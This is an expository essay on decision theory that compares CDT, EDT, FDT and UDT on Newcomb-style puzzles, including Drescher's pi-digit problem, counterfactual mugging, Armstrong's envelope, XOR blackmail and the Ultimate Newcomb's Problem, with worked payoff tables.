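| FDT | the decision rule | no | no | one box |

Updateless CDT doesn't need an account of mathematical causes. An experimenter could randomly assign decision rules to many people before Omega examined them, with a new digit for each person. The results would match Drescher's count of many choosers. Logical causes matter in cases such as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where physically changing one agent would not change the copy. MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an epistemic problem in such cases, because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn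 what depends on its decision function.

Their version of FDT that conditions on what the agent has seen is harder to test because the order of the agent's reasoning is unclear. If the agent first imagines an act, lets the forecast follow from it, and then adds the premise that the box is full, the digit has to change with the act. The agent then takes both boxes for the billion, as the original TDT agent does. If it first revises its view of the digit and then holds the digit and the full box fixed, it takes both boxes for only $1,000. Their formula suggests the first order, but they expect this theory to disagree with EDT about a blackmail problem with a similar either-or rule, which suggests the second.

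Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes decision theorists for often using causal diagrams as informal aids, and uses explicit equations instead. Each variable is a function of its causes and a random term, and an agent is a particular set of values for all the random terms. Sjölander compares theories by how much a population would win on average if everyone in it followed a given theory. In the opaque problem, this average depends on how much a person's theory affects Omega's forecast. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT does better than EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a "two-box" forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

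Sjölander's model covers only the opaque box, so it has no equation for a visible box or a digit of pi. Both are easy to add if Omega picks a new position in pi for each person. The position is then a random term, and the digit is a fixed function of it. If Omega's forecast always follows the theory, the equations reproduce Drescher's count, but the modeler again has to choose to leave out any arrow from the theory to the digit.

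The equations fit less well if Omega uses the same position for everybody. The digit is then a constant, and the 0.1 probability that it is zero exists only in the agents' beliefs. Sjölander has a separate variable for those beliefs, but assumes when comparing theories that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct. Here, an agent could have correct expectations about its winnings only if it already knew whether the digit was zero.

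## When the agent can work out the hidden digit

Drescher gave his agent a billion-dollar stake in the digit of pi to expose a fault in TDT. Without that stake, the digit matters only because it helps determine whether the million is in the box, and an agent might do better by calculating it. Omega still fills the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, or the digit is zero.

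If the agent knows that the digit is not zero, it faces the ordinary visible-box problem, where Omega puts the million in the box if the agent is willing to one-box. If the agent knows that the digit is zero, the rule is reversed, and Omega fills the box only for agents that would take both. An agent with a policy of leaving the thousand would then miss out on the million as well.

### What the digit is worth

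Let z be the agent's probability that the digit is zero. UDT favors one-boxing at a full box when z is below 999/1,999, or about 0.49975. The threshold is just below one half because an agent that takes both boxes always gets the $1,000, while a one-boxer gets it only when the box is empty. At z = 0.5, taking both is worth $501,000 on average and one-boxing $500,500.

With z at 0.1, one-boxing is worth $900,100. An agent that knows the digit can do better by one-boxing when the digit is not zero and taking both when it is. Omega then fills the box every time, and the agent expects

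0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,100.

Such an agent should pay up to $100,000 to learn the digit. For any z below the threshold, the information is worth z × $1,000,000, so its value peaks at about $499,750, when the agent's uncertainty is close to 50/50.

Working out the digit doesn't help an agent that follows CDT. It takes both boxes whenever it sees the million, whatever the digit is, so its expected payoff is still $101,000. EDT has the same problem here as it does with a perfect Omega. From the digit and the full box, the agent can infer the forecast and therefore its own choice, so the other choice has probability zero.

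### Who knows the digit, and when

The figure of $1,000,100 assumes that Omega's simulation of the agent knows the digit too. Other arrangements give other results.

| Who knows the digit | Best plan for a full box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its simulation | One box, or both if the digit is zero | $1,000,100 |
| Neither | One box | $900,100 |
| Only the agent, after the forecast | One box without the digit, both with it | $901,000 |

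In the last row, Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box and had not yet calculated anything. The agent then does the calculation in front of the box. Omega never examined the choice the agent makes in this new state, so that choice has no bearing on the contents, and every theory recommends taking both boxes. The agent finds the million nine times in ten and gets the thousand every time. The extra $900 comes from being in a state Omega had not examined. The agent takes both boxes whatever the digit is, so any other fact that put it in such a state would be worth as much.

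The first row can apply even if the agent calculates the digit after Omega makes its forecast. If Omega's simulation continues through the calculation, it will get the same digit as the agent, because pi has only one digit in that position. If a coin that landed after the forecast replaced the digit, the first row would apply only if Omega could also foresee the toss.

### A digit of pi in place of a coin

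When neither the agent nor its simulation knows the digit, a UDT agent treats it as random, with a one in ten chance of being zero. It is less clear what an agent should do once it has calculated the digit. The standard test is a variant of counterfactual mugging, the problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. In the original, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

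In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega reports that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay the $100 if the digit were even. Nesov thought this problem was essentially the same as the coin version. He wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

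Drescher's Omega only has to forecast a choice made with pi as it is, while Nesov's has to work out what the agent would do if the digit had the opposite parity. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, and an agent's program might calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. An ordinary simulation of this agent would pay, which doesn't show what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's answer was that Omega finds the step that calculates the parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the edited program. The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

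Wei Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the parity of the number zero instead. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit were, because that depends on how Omega edits the program. An agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself so that the edited version would pay. Dai saw no such difficulty if Omega tells the simulated agent that the digit is even, because anyone can run a program on a given input. Nesov replied that knowledge of a far digit enters a program at one identifiable place, whereas the parity of 1 affects so much else that editing it would be much harder.

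Dai also suggested a way to justify paying without supposing that pi could have been different. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit really is even or Omega has altered the calculation in a simulation. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit. This reduces Nesov's case to ordinary uncertainty about which program one is, but the argument works only if Omega actually runs such simulations.

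### Writing a program that will know more

Dai's original version of UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, used ordinary expected utility to handle mathematical uncertainty. He called this a "temporary placeholder", but an argument in Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* seems to justify keeping it permanently.

Slepnev imagines an AI that has to write another program, P, which will face counterfactual mugging on the millionth digit of pi. P will have enough computing power to calculate the digit, but the AI does not. The AI gets P's winnings and bears its losses. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so the AI is in effect accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If odd and even are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950, and the AI should write a program that pays.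 If the digit is even, P will pay the $100 despite having proved that the $10,000 was never available.

UDT is appealing because its followers already act as they would have wanted to be bound to act, so they don't need to bind themselves in advance. If that is right, the AI should also pay when it faces the mugging itself, after acquiring the computing power and calculating the digit. Slepnev inferred that a UDT agent may need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using to compare policies even after proving some of the statements false. He found this startling. The digit may by then be as obvious to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4, but the agent would still make sacrifices for the sake of worlds where the digit is different.

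The argument is convincing about what the AI should write, since the AI has only its odds to go on, but less convincing about an agent that always knew the digit. One commenter pointed out that if the "coin" were a statement like 1 = 1, the agent would have known the answer from the start and would never have wanted to bind itself. So an agent's reason to pay depends on what it had not yet worked out when it would have made the commitment, and Slepnev's argument doesn't determine when that is.

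### Mathematics the agent has already proved

Another commenter on Slepnev's essay argued that an agent learns a different kind of thing from a proof than from a coin toss. UDT begins with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent that sees a coin land learns only where it is in that collection. An agent that proves the digit is even learns that some of those worlds were never possible, so it may have misjudged its policies from the beginning. The commenter did not know how an agent should weigh its earlier and later judgments of a policy, but leaned towards refusing to pay.

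Another objection is that if the digit is odd, it makes little sense for Omega to ask what the agent would have done after checking that it was even, because a correct check would have shown that it was odd. A reply in the same discussion proposed comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can both be proved, because anything follows from a falsehood. Omega would go by the shorter proof. If the agent's program plainly instructs it to pay, the proof that it pays is short, while a proof that it refuses has to include the calculation of a million digits. But there might be a very short proof that a particular digit is odd, and Dai worried that an agent would then lose the prize through no fault of its policy.

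Even if an agent should keep its early mathematical opinions, it may have none worth keeping. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as computation proceeds. They call such an agent's starting probabilities "terrible" because they can be almost anything before the agent has had time to think. A more powerful reasoner can have the opposite problem. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the digits of pi have a very short description, while a sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. A strong enough reasoner that favors short descriptions therefore already expects the true digits and has no state of ignorance to return to.

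The essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an agent that ignores what it later proves may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. It suggests that an agent should make commitments using everything it currently knows, including mathematics. Such an agent does well against the predictors it anticipates, but it may lose to one that examined it before it committed.

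Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes a compromise. In his example, Omega asks for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have given $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. UDT pays forever, since the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that eventually takes each fact into account would pay for a while and then stop. The standard objection is that such an agent would want to commit beforehand to paying forever. Demski answers that this is true only if the agent trusts its early probabilities, and an agent that is still learning which probabilities to endorse has little reason to trust them. He uses the idea of eventual learning to expose the problem and doesn't claim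 that rationality requires it.

### What the predictor holds fixed

A more precise suggestion is that the agent should use information that the predictor holds fixed when predicting what the agent would do. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. The agent watches a few practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin once more, asking the agent for $10 on heads and giving it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

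*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a similar example in which an extra bit matches the deciding bit 75% of the time. The agent wins $2 if the deciding bit is 1, provided it would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. Always being willing to pay earns 50 cents on average. The agent earns 62.5 cents on average if it looks at the extra bit first and is willing to pay only when that bit is 1. This advantage depends on Omega keeping the extra bit fixed when it imagines the deciding bit coming out differently. If Omega would change both, the agent should choose its policy without looking.

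The same test explains why an agent should use the digit in Drescher's problem when its simulation knows it too. Suppose that Omega instead tells the agent the true digit but tells the simulation a digit drawn at random, and neither can check what it is told. If the agent follows the digit it hears, one-boxing unless the digit is zero, it expects $820,190. If it one-boxes at a full box whatever digit it hears, it expects $900,100. Following the digit does worse here because the simulation may have followed a different one. The agent's reason to ignore the digit therefore lies in how Omega made its forecast. *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests more generally that what looks like concern for mathematically impossible worlds may really be an attempt to control the predictor's computation.

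The test does not help when there is no definite fact about what the predictor would find. *Doubts about Updatelessness* compares two reasoners that both know a certain digit is 1. Omega will reward each of them if it would have paid had the digit been 0. To find out, Omega makes a copy of each reasoner and alters the calculations of the digit that Omega can recognize. One reasoner calculates the digit in ways that Omega fails to recognize, so its copy still believes the digit is 1, realizes that it is in a test, and pays. The other uses obvious methods, so its copy believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Only the first gets the reward, although the two differ in how they think, not in what they would do with the true digit. The paper calls this problem unfair and doubts that there is any correct answer to what would follow if a digit of pi were different. That doubt weakens the case for ignoring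 proofs in counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't affect Drescher's digit problem, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a different pi.

### An agent that can calculate the forecast

An agent that knows the digit and sees a full box can deduce what Omega predicted. In 2010, Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can calculate the prediction directly. The large box is opaque again, but the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's whole program, so it has to reason about the program in general terms. In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher credits Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemmas that have the same difficulty.

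The agent's extra power works against it as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it forecast.
2. Given either forecast, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent therefore takes both.
4. The predictor can't carry out the first step from the agent's side, but it can see that the agent will take both whatever the simulation shows. It leaves the box empty.

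The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor would have to rely on the general fact that the forecast matches its choice, so it would one-box and get $1,000,000. The extra computing power, which was worth $100,000 in the digit problem, leaves the agent $999,000 worse off here.

An agent using UDT can disregard seeing a full box when it compares policies. But in this problem the agent learns the forecast by calculating it, and UDT has no standard way to disregard a result the agent has already derived.

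*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a simpler game with the same structure, due to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors writes 9. The UDT agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1. The human gets more money by reasoning correctly about the agent, despite being unable to simulate it.

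One critic of Drescher's problem argued that the predictor might as well be a rock, since its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the agent should therefore take both boxes. Drescher replied that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but that the question is whether agents should use that sense.

### Searching for proofs

Researchers have formalized the problem using a proof-based version of UDT. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some available policy leads to each one. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets such an agent against an Omega that also searches for proofs but uses different axioms. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC,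 a set of axioms for set theory, is stronger and proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true.

| What the agent searches | What Omega searches | Agent's choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Both | $1,000 |

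The agent in the top row can't follow Omega's unlimited search, but its axioms imply that Omega's proofs are trustworthy. It also knows that its own search must end and that Peano arithmetic can therefore prove what the agent does. From these facts it quickly derives that Omega will predict "one box" if and only if the agent one-boxes. It finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and no proof of a higher payoff, so it one-boxes.

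The agent in the bottom row has an unlimited search, so it can follow all of Omega's limited search. If Omega forecasts "one box", the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If Omega forecasts "both", the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of a better outcome, so it again takes both. Omega can prove all this briefly from its stronger axioms, so it leaves the box empty.

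A commenter noted that the losing agent can't prove from its axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent, so the agent may be right not to rely on the forecast matching its choice. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing and fails to prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

An obvious remedy, given this contrast, is to have the agent look for short proofs first and commit to a choice before it simulates the predictor. A short general argument that the forecast will match the choice would then lead it to one-box. But it is hard to find a rule for when the agent should stop looking. If it always stopped early, it would miss useful facts, such as the digit in Drescher's earlier problem.

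Drescher proposed two changes to defeat agents that rely on stopping early. In one, the agent gets nothing unless it writes out a complete simulation of the predictor before announcing its choice. A defender of stopping early replied that the agent could commit to one-boxing first and write out the simulation afterwards. The predictor would only have to follow the agent as far as the commitment and prove that nothing the agent calculated later would change it. This requires the agent to choose its output in separate pieces, and the defender conceded that the agent might also have trouble proving that its later self would write out the simulation correctly.

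Drescher's other change is to encrypt the rules of the game, with the complete simulation as the key. The agent must simulate the predictor before it can learn that it is playing Newcomb's problem, so it has nothing to commit to in advance. The defender suggested that the agent could use the simulation to read the rules and then ignore it when reasoning about the predictor. Drescher asked on what principle a UDT agent would discard conclusions it had already reached, and the defender had no good answer.

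## Alpha's envelope, the termite letter and the matching numbers

In Drescher's digit problem, an agent that takes both boxes seems to be choosing a digit of pi, but Omega's forecast of its choice also helps determine what is in the box. This makes the mistake about the digit harder to isolate. In the first two problems below, the choice affects only whether a predictor appears. The third adds a prize that the predictor does control, and in that problem CDT and EDT give the same answer, which differs from FDT's.

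### Alpha's envelope

Stuart Armstrong's *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (2010) reduces Drescher's problem to an envelope and a banknote. A friend called Alpha tosses a coin, or checks the parity of a far digit of pi, to decide whether to put £1,000,000 or nothing in an envelope for the agent. The agent is about to open it when Omega appears. Omega always tells the truth, knows what Alpha did and has predicted what the agent will do. It offers the agent a £10 note and says it predicted the agent would refuse the note if and only if the envelope contains the million.

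Armstrong later clarified that Alpha sends the envelope whether or not Omega appears, and that the agent keeps it either way. Armstrong also clarified that Omega claims only that the two facts match, not that either makes the other true.

Omega can therefore truthfully make this statement only to a refuser whose envelope is full or a taker whose envelope is empty. Suppose it comes whenever the statement would be true and otherwise stays away.

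| Envelope | If Omega came, the agent would | What happens | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | refuse the note | Omega comes, the agent refuses | £1,000,000 |
| Full | take the note | Omega stays away | £1,000,000 |
| Empty | refuse the note | Omega stays away | £0 |
| Empty | take the note | Omega comes, the agent takes £10 | £10 |

With a fair coin, takers average £500,005 and refusers £500,000. Both groups get the million half the time, but takers also get £10 when they don't get the million. Refusers never get money from Omega, because they meet it only when they are about to refuse.

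Vladimir Nesov set this out formally in the comments. In his formula, the agent's winnings are

£1,000,000 × A + £10 × t × O,

where A is 1 if the envelope is full, t is 1 if the agent would take the note, and O is 1 if Omega comes. The agent's policy affects t and O but not A. Refusing makes the second term zero, and taking can only make it zero or more, so the agent should take the note even if it has no idea how often Omega comes. Nesov compared refusing to selling a dietary supplement to people who have already won the lottery, and then taking it oneself in the hope of winning. The sales would make users of the supplement more likely to be lottery winners without helping anyone to win.

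EDT recommends refusing the note because, given that Omega has come and made its statement, your choice is conclusive evidence of whether the envelope is full (if you refuse) or empty (if you take the note). CDT recommends taking the note, since the envelope's contents are already fixed and £10 is better than nothing. FDT and UDT also recommend taking it, although they disagree with CDT about the visible box. Yudkowsky took the note too. He reasoned that if he were the sort of person who refused, Omega would have told him something else, but the digit of pi would have been the same. He admitted he still couldn't say how to compute this formally. By his original test of dependence, a TDT agent would refuse the note if Alpha used a digit of pi and could take it if Alpha used a coin.

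### The refuser's best argument

One commenter on Armstrong's problem repeatedly pointed out that Omega has already appeared. A determined taker who meets Omega has an empty envelope, and a determined refuser has a full one. The commenter claimed to be a more complicated decision-making system than either, able to take or refuse the note depending on which was to its advantage. Refusing guarantees a million, so they refused. They accepted that someone might call this luck, but replied that they could be lucky in this way because they had not settled on a policy before Omega arrived.

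This argument is better than it first looks, because the commenter would leave with £1,000,000, and anyone who met Omega and took the note would leave with £10. But Omega predicts how the deliberation will end, so an agent that thinks it over and then refuses counts as a refuser, even if it did not know that it would refuse. On half of all occasions, the same agent opens an empty envelope with nobody there to offer it £10. Another commenter replied that the agent can't treat its choice as open and also treat Omega's presence as given.

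The three theories differ in what they let vary when comparing taking with refusing. CDT holds both the envelope and Omega's visit fixed, so taking adds £10. FDT holds the envelope fixed and lets the visit vary, and taking is again better. EDT holds the visit fixed and lets the envelope vary, which is the only way to make refusing look better. Alpha tossed the coin without regard to the agent or to Omega, so it is hard to see why the envelope should vary.

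A commenter who admitted falling for the problem called it an elaborate trap for people who have learned to one-box. In the original Newcomb's problem, one-boxers point out that those who leave the small prize end up rich. Here, everyone who meets Omega and leaves the small prize also ends up rich, but leaving it does not help them.

### When refusing would be right

Some readers refused the £10 for a more practical reason. The million is worth 100,000 times as much as the note, so refusing is the safer choice for anyone who sees more than about a one in 100,000 chance that they have misunderstood the problem and that refusing really would bring the million. One reader was only about 95% sure of having understood it. Armstrong answered with a sequel in which Omega replaces the note with a check for £100,000. Takers then average £550,000, while refusers still average £500,000. The reader,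 who had refused the £10 in case they had misread the problem and not to defend EDT, said they would take the check.

Refusing is correct under some misreadings of the problem. One commenter wrote the problem as a program in which the agent gets no money unless Omega can truthfully make its statement. Refusers then average £500,000, because they get £1,000,000 when the coin favors them and nothing otherwise. Takers average £5, because they get £10 when the coin goes against them and nothing otherwise. Every theory that compares policies recommends refusing in this version, because the agent's policy determines whether it ever receives a full envelope. Armstrong's clarification that the envelope comes anyway rules this version out.

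Omega might also visit refusers whose envelopes are empty, make some other true statement, and offer them a £10 note, which they would then accept. Such refusers average £500,005, the same as takers. So the £5 advantage of taking depends on what Omega does when it can't make the original statement, which Armstrong left up to Omega.

### The termite letter

An EDT agent that refuses £10 for the sake of good news loses little, but it can lose far more to a greedier predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher known for honesty, who has access to the agent's source code, exploits this possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner.

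A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000, explaining that it sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or has termites and will not pay. The predictor forecasts her response, finds that the condition holds, and sends her the letter.

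The problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation XOR ("exactly one of these is true"). Yudkowsky objects in his *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there, and it does not threaten to do anything if she refuses.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
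|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, pay $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

The termites cost $10,000 on average under either policy. Paying adds $1,000 in the 99% of cases in which a payer receives the letter. (Levinstein and Soares calculate as if a payer also lost the $1,000 when no letter came, which would make the average $11,000. The comparison comes out the same way.)

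An EDT agent that holds the letter pays. It can be certain that it has no termites if it pays and that it has them if it refuses, so it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, it would pay any sum below $1,000,000, and a predictor that asked for $900,000 would leave it $901,000 poorer on average. Yet before any letter came, the same agent would spend up to $990 to bind itself to refusing the $1,000 demand.

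Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor can extract money from an EDT agent by sending it carefully designed good news. They think this is a better case against EDT than the smoking lesion, because two standard defenses of EDT fail here. Ellery Eells's tickle defense assumes that a gene could affect smoking only through a desire to smoke. An agent that notices the desire already has the bad news, so smoking tells it nothing more. In the termite problem, the predictor chose when to write based on the act itself, so an agent that knows all its own desires still learns something from whether it pays.

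Richard Jeffrey proposed the other defense, ratification, under which an agent should choose an act only if the act still looks best on the assumption that the agent has finally decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an EDT agent pays even when it knows it will pay, because it still associates refusing with termites. This answer requires the predictor to foresee even a last-second slip. If the predictor foresaw only decisions, an agent that decided to pay but accidentally kept its money would still have no termites. Paying would then fail Jeffrey's test and refusing would pass it.

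With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent refuses to pay only if it assigns probability zero to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, reply that a theory can't claim to be the right one if its followers do well only after someone else has found the best act and convinced them they will choose it.

### Refusing for two different reasons

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing the demand, and under both theories the agent's choice doesn't affect the 1% chance of termites. They differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose she receives the letter, refuses to pay, and has termites. According to CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and she would have been $1,000 poorer. The letter would then have been false, even though the predictor is assumed to make no mistakes. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment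 and sent nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares regard CDT's answer as a sign of what goes wrong elsewhere, because CDT's recommendation to two-box also depends on imagining that a reliable predictor fails. Here the answer does no harm, because the letter has no effect on the house.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes correspondence between Soares and an anonymous critic who made a more careful case for paying. The critic agreed that refusing is the best plan before the letter comes. But if the predictor is perfect, a homeowner who receives the letter and pays can't have termites. The critic argued that, once the letter has come, paying therefore seems to let the owner bring about a house without termites. On this view, the best plan changes from refusing to paying when the letter arrives.

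Soares replied by listing the four combinations of letter and termites. The predictor's rule allows only two of them to occur for any given agent:

| | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | no letter | letter |
| The agent would refuse | letter | no letter |

The agent chooses the row, and nature determines the column. Soares therefore sees paying as spending $1,000 to ensure that the letter arrives only if the house has no termites. He advises an agent holding the letter to keep comparing whole rows, without first ruling out the combinations that the letter seems to exclude.

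Soares also explained what refusing accomplishes, writing that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To make its forecast, the predictor has to consider what the agent would do if it had the letter and no termites. If the agent would refuse, that situation contradicts the predictor's rule, so the predictor never brings it about. Refusing can't remove termites, but the agent's willingness to refuse prevents the letter from coming when the house is sound.

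The critic suspected that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, and that this might excuse a theory that handles them badly. Soares answered that every decision problem contains contradictory branches in this sense, since a deterministic agent will do only one of the things it considers. He added that the termite problem doesn't need a perfect predictor and could work at 51% accuracy if the damage were large enough compared with the demand.

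The expected losses support his claim. At 99% accuracy, an EDT agent expects to lose about $1,100 if it pays and $500,000 if it refuses. At 51%, an agent that pays is still slightly less likely to have termites, but this lowers its expected damage by only about $790, so an EDT agent would refuse a demand for $1,000. It would pay if termites caused more than about $1.26 million in damage. FDT and CDT recommend refusing at every level of accuracy.

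The critic's last reply was that FDT may be best in advance, but that people who care about their own lives from now on should do whatever is best given what they now know, as CDT recommends. That is a serious objection to one-boxing when you can see that the box is full. It doesn't support paying in response to the letter, because CDT also recommends refusing.

### Counting only the people with letters

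Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. Letters go to the 9,900 payers with sound houses and the 100 refusers with termites. Someone who interviewed only people with letters would find that every payer had lost $1,000 and every refuser had lost $1,000,000.

This resembles the argument one-boxers make when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich, but it leaves out the people who received no letter. When they are included, refusers lose $990 less on average than payers. Schwarz, who disputes that FDT agents do better, would compare agents who face the same problem. His test and a survey of everyone disagree when the visible box is full, but both favor refusing in the termite case. When two homeowners with letters both have termites, or both don't, the only difference between paying and refusing is that the payer loses $1,000 more. Paying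 seems better only in a survey that pools infested and sound houses after the predictor has chosen which owners get letters.

Levinstein and Soares expect some readers to be tempted to pay, and hope the temptation will fade once those readers see FDT's analysis. Counting the infested houses in each group will probably do more to remove it for many people, and the count requires no theory of mathematical counterfactuals.

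### The matching numbers

In the envelope and termite problems, EDT recommends the wrong act by the standards of both CDT and FDT. In 2013 Yudkowsky published the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, in which CDT and EDT recommend the same act and FDT recommends the other.

The small box holds $1,000. The large box shows a number, here 1033, and Omega's bank pays the agent $1,000,000 if that number is prime. Omega puts a prime number in the box if it predicts that the agent will take only the large box, and a composite (non-prime) number if it predicts that the agent will take both. Omega is right 99.9% of the time. A lottery also draws a random number each round and pays the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite, whichever boxes the agent takes. The agent has played thousands of rounds in which the two numbers differed. Today the lottery has also drawn 1033.

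The number 1033 is prime, but the agent isn't supposed to know this. Yudkowsky gives it two minutes and no calculator, and a runaway trolley will hit it if it tries to factor the number. The agent can therefore see into the large box but can't tell whether the box is worth anything, so without the lottery this would be the opaque problem.

CDT recommends taking both boxes. Both numbers are already fixed, and the small box adds $1,000.

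EDT recommends one-boxing in the opaque problem, but it recommends taking both boxes here because the two numbers match. If the agent takes both boxes, Omega almost certainly foresaw this and chose a composite number, so the lottery's number is composite too. Ignoring Omega's rare mistakes, the agent then expects $2,001,000, mostly from the lottery. If it takes one box, both numbers are prime and it expects $1,000,000.

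Under FDT, Omega's number depends on the output of the agent's decision function, but the lottery's number doesn't. If the output were different, the numbers might not match. The lottery therefore contributes the same amount to both options, and one-boxing is better because it earns Omega's million.

In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Soares compares the theories' average winnings. He assumes Omega copies the lottery's number whenever it can without making a wrong forecast. Let p be the chance that the lottery draws a composite number, and suppose Omega never errs.

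A CDT agent takes both boxes in every round, so Omega's number is always composite. The agent gets $1,000 each time, plus $2,000,000 whenever the lottery pays out.

An EDT agent takes both boxes if the numbers match and one box if they differ. If the lottery's number is composite, Omega can copy it, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $2,001,000. If it is prime, Omega can't copy it, because the agent would then take both boxes and Omega's prime would be a wrong forecast. Omega shows a different prime instead, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

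An FDT agent always one-boxes, so Omega's number is always prime. The two numbers match only when the lottery's number is also prime. The agent gets $1,000,000 in those rounds and $3,000,000 in the others.

| Theory | Lottery number composite | Lottery number prime | Average winnings | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $2,001,000 (match) | $1,000 (no match) | $1,000 + p × $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
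| EDT | $2,001,000 (match) | $1,000,000 (no match) | $1,000,000 + p × $1,001,000 | $1,500,500 |
| FDT | $3,000,000 (no match) | $1,000,000 (match) | $1,000,000 + p × $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

In the rounds where the numbers match, EDT and CDT agents leave with $2,001,000 and FDT agents leave with $1,000,000. As with the letter, this is because the agents reach the situation under different circumstances. An FDT agent sees matching numbers only when the lottery doesn't pay, while an EDT agent sees them only when it does, and misses Omega's million in exactly those rounds.

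### Whether the problem makes sense

When the lottery draws a prime, Omega can accurately predict an EDT agent by showing a different prime, and there are always more primes to choose from. The agent takes one box whenever the two numbers differ, even if both are prime. One reader overlooked this option and thought that Omega could not be an accurate predictor of an EDT agent. If Omega copied the lottery's prime, the reader argued, the agent would take both boxes, so Omega should have shown a composite number. If Omega showed a composite number, the agent would take one box, so Omega should have shown a prime.

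A related complaint, that the problem's conditions conflict for an EDT agent, is correct. Yudkowsky stipulated that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's, but also that Omega knows the lottery's number and predicts well even when the two match. If the lottery draws 1033, Omega has to avoid 1033 when facing an EDT agent, so its choice depends on the draw. An agent that always takes one box causes no conflict, because Omega can choose any prime. The problem still works under the weaker stipulation that the lottery draws its number without regard to Omega or the agent. FDT's argument needs only this, since it assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the lottery and makes no assumption about whether the lottery affects Omega.

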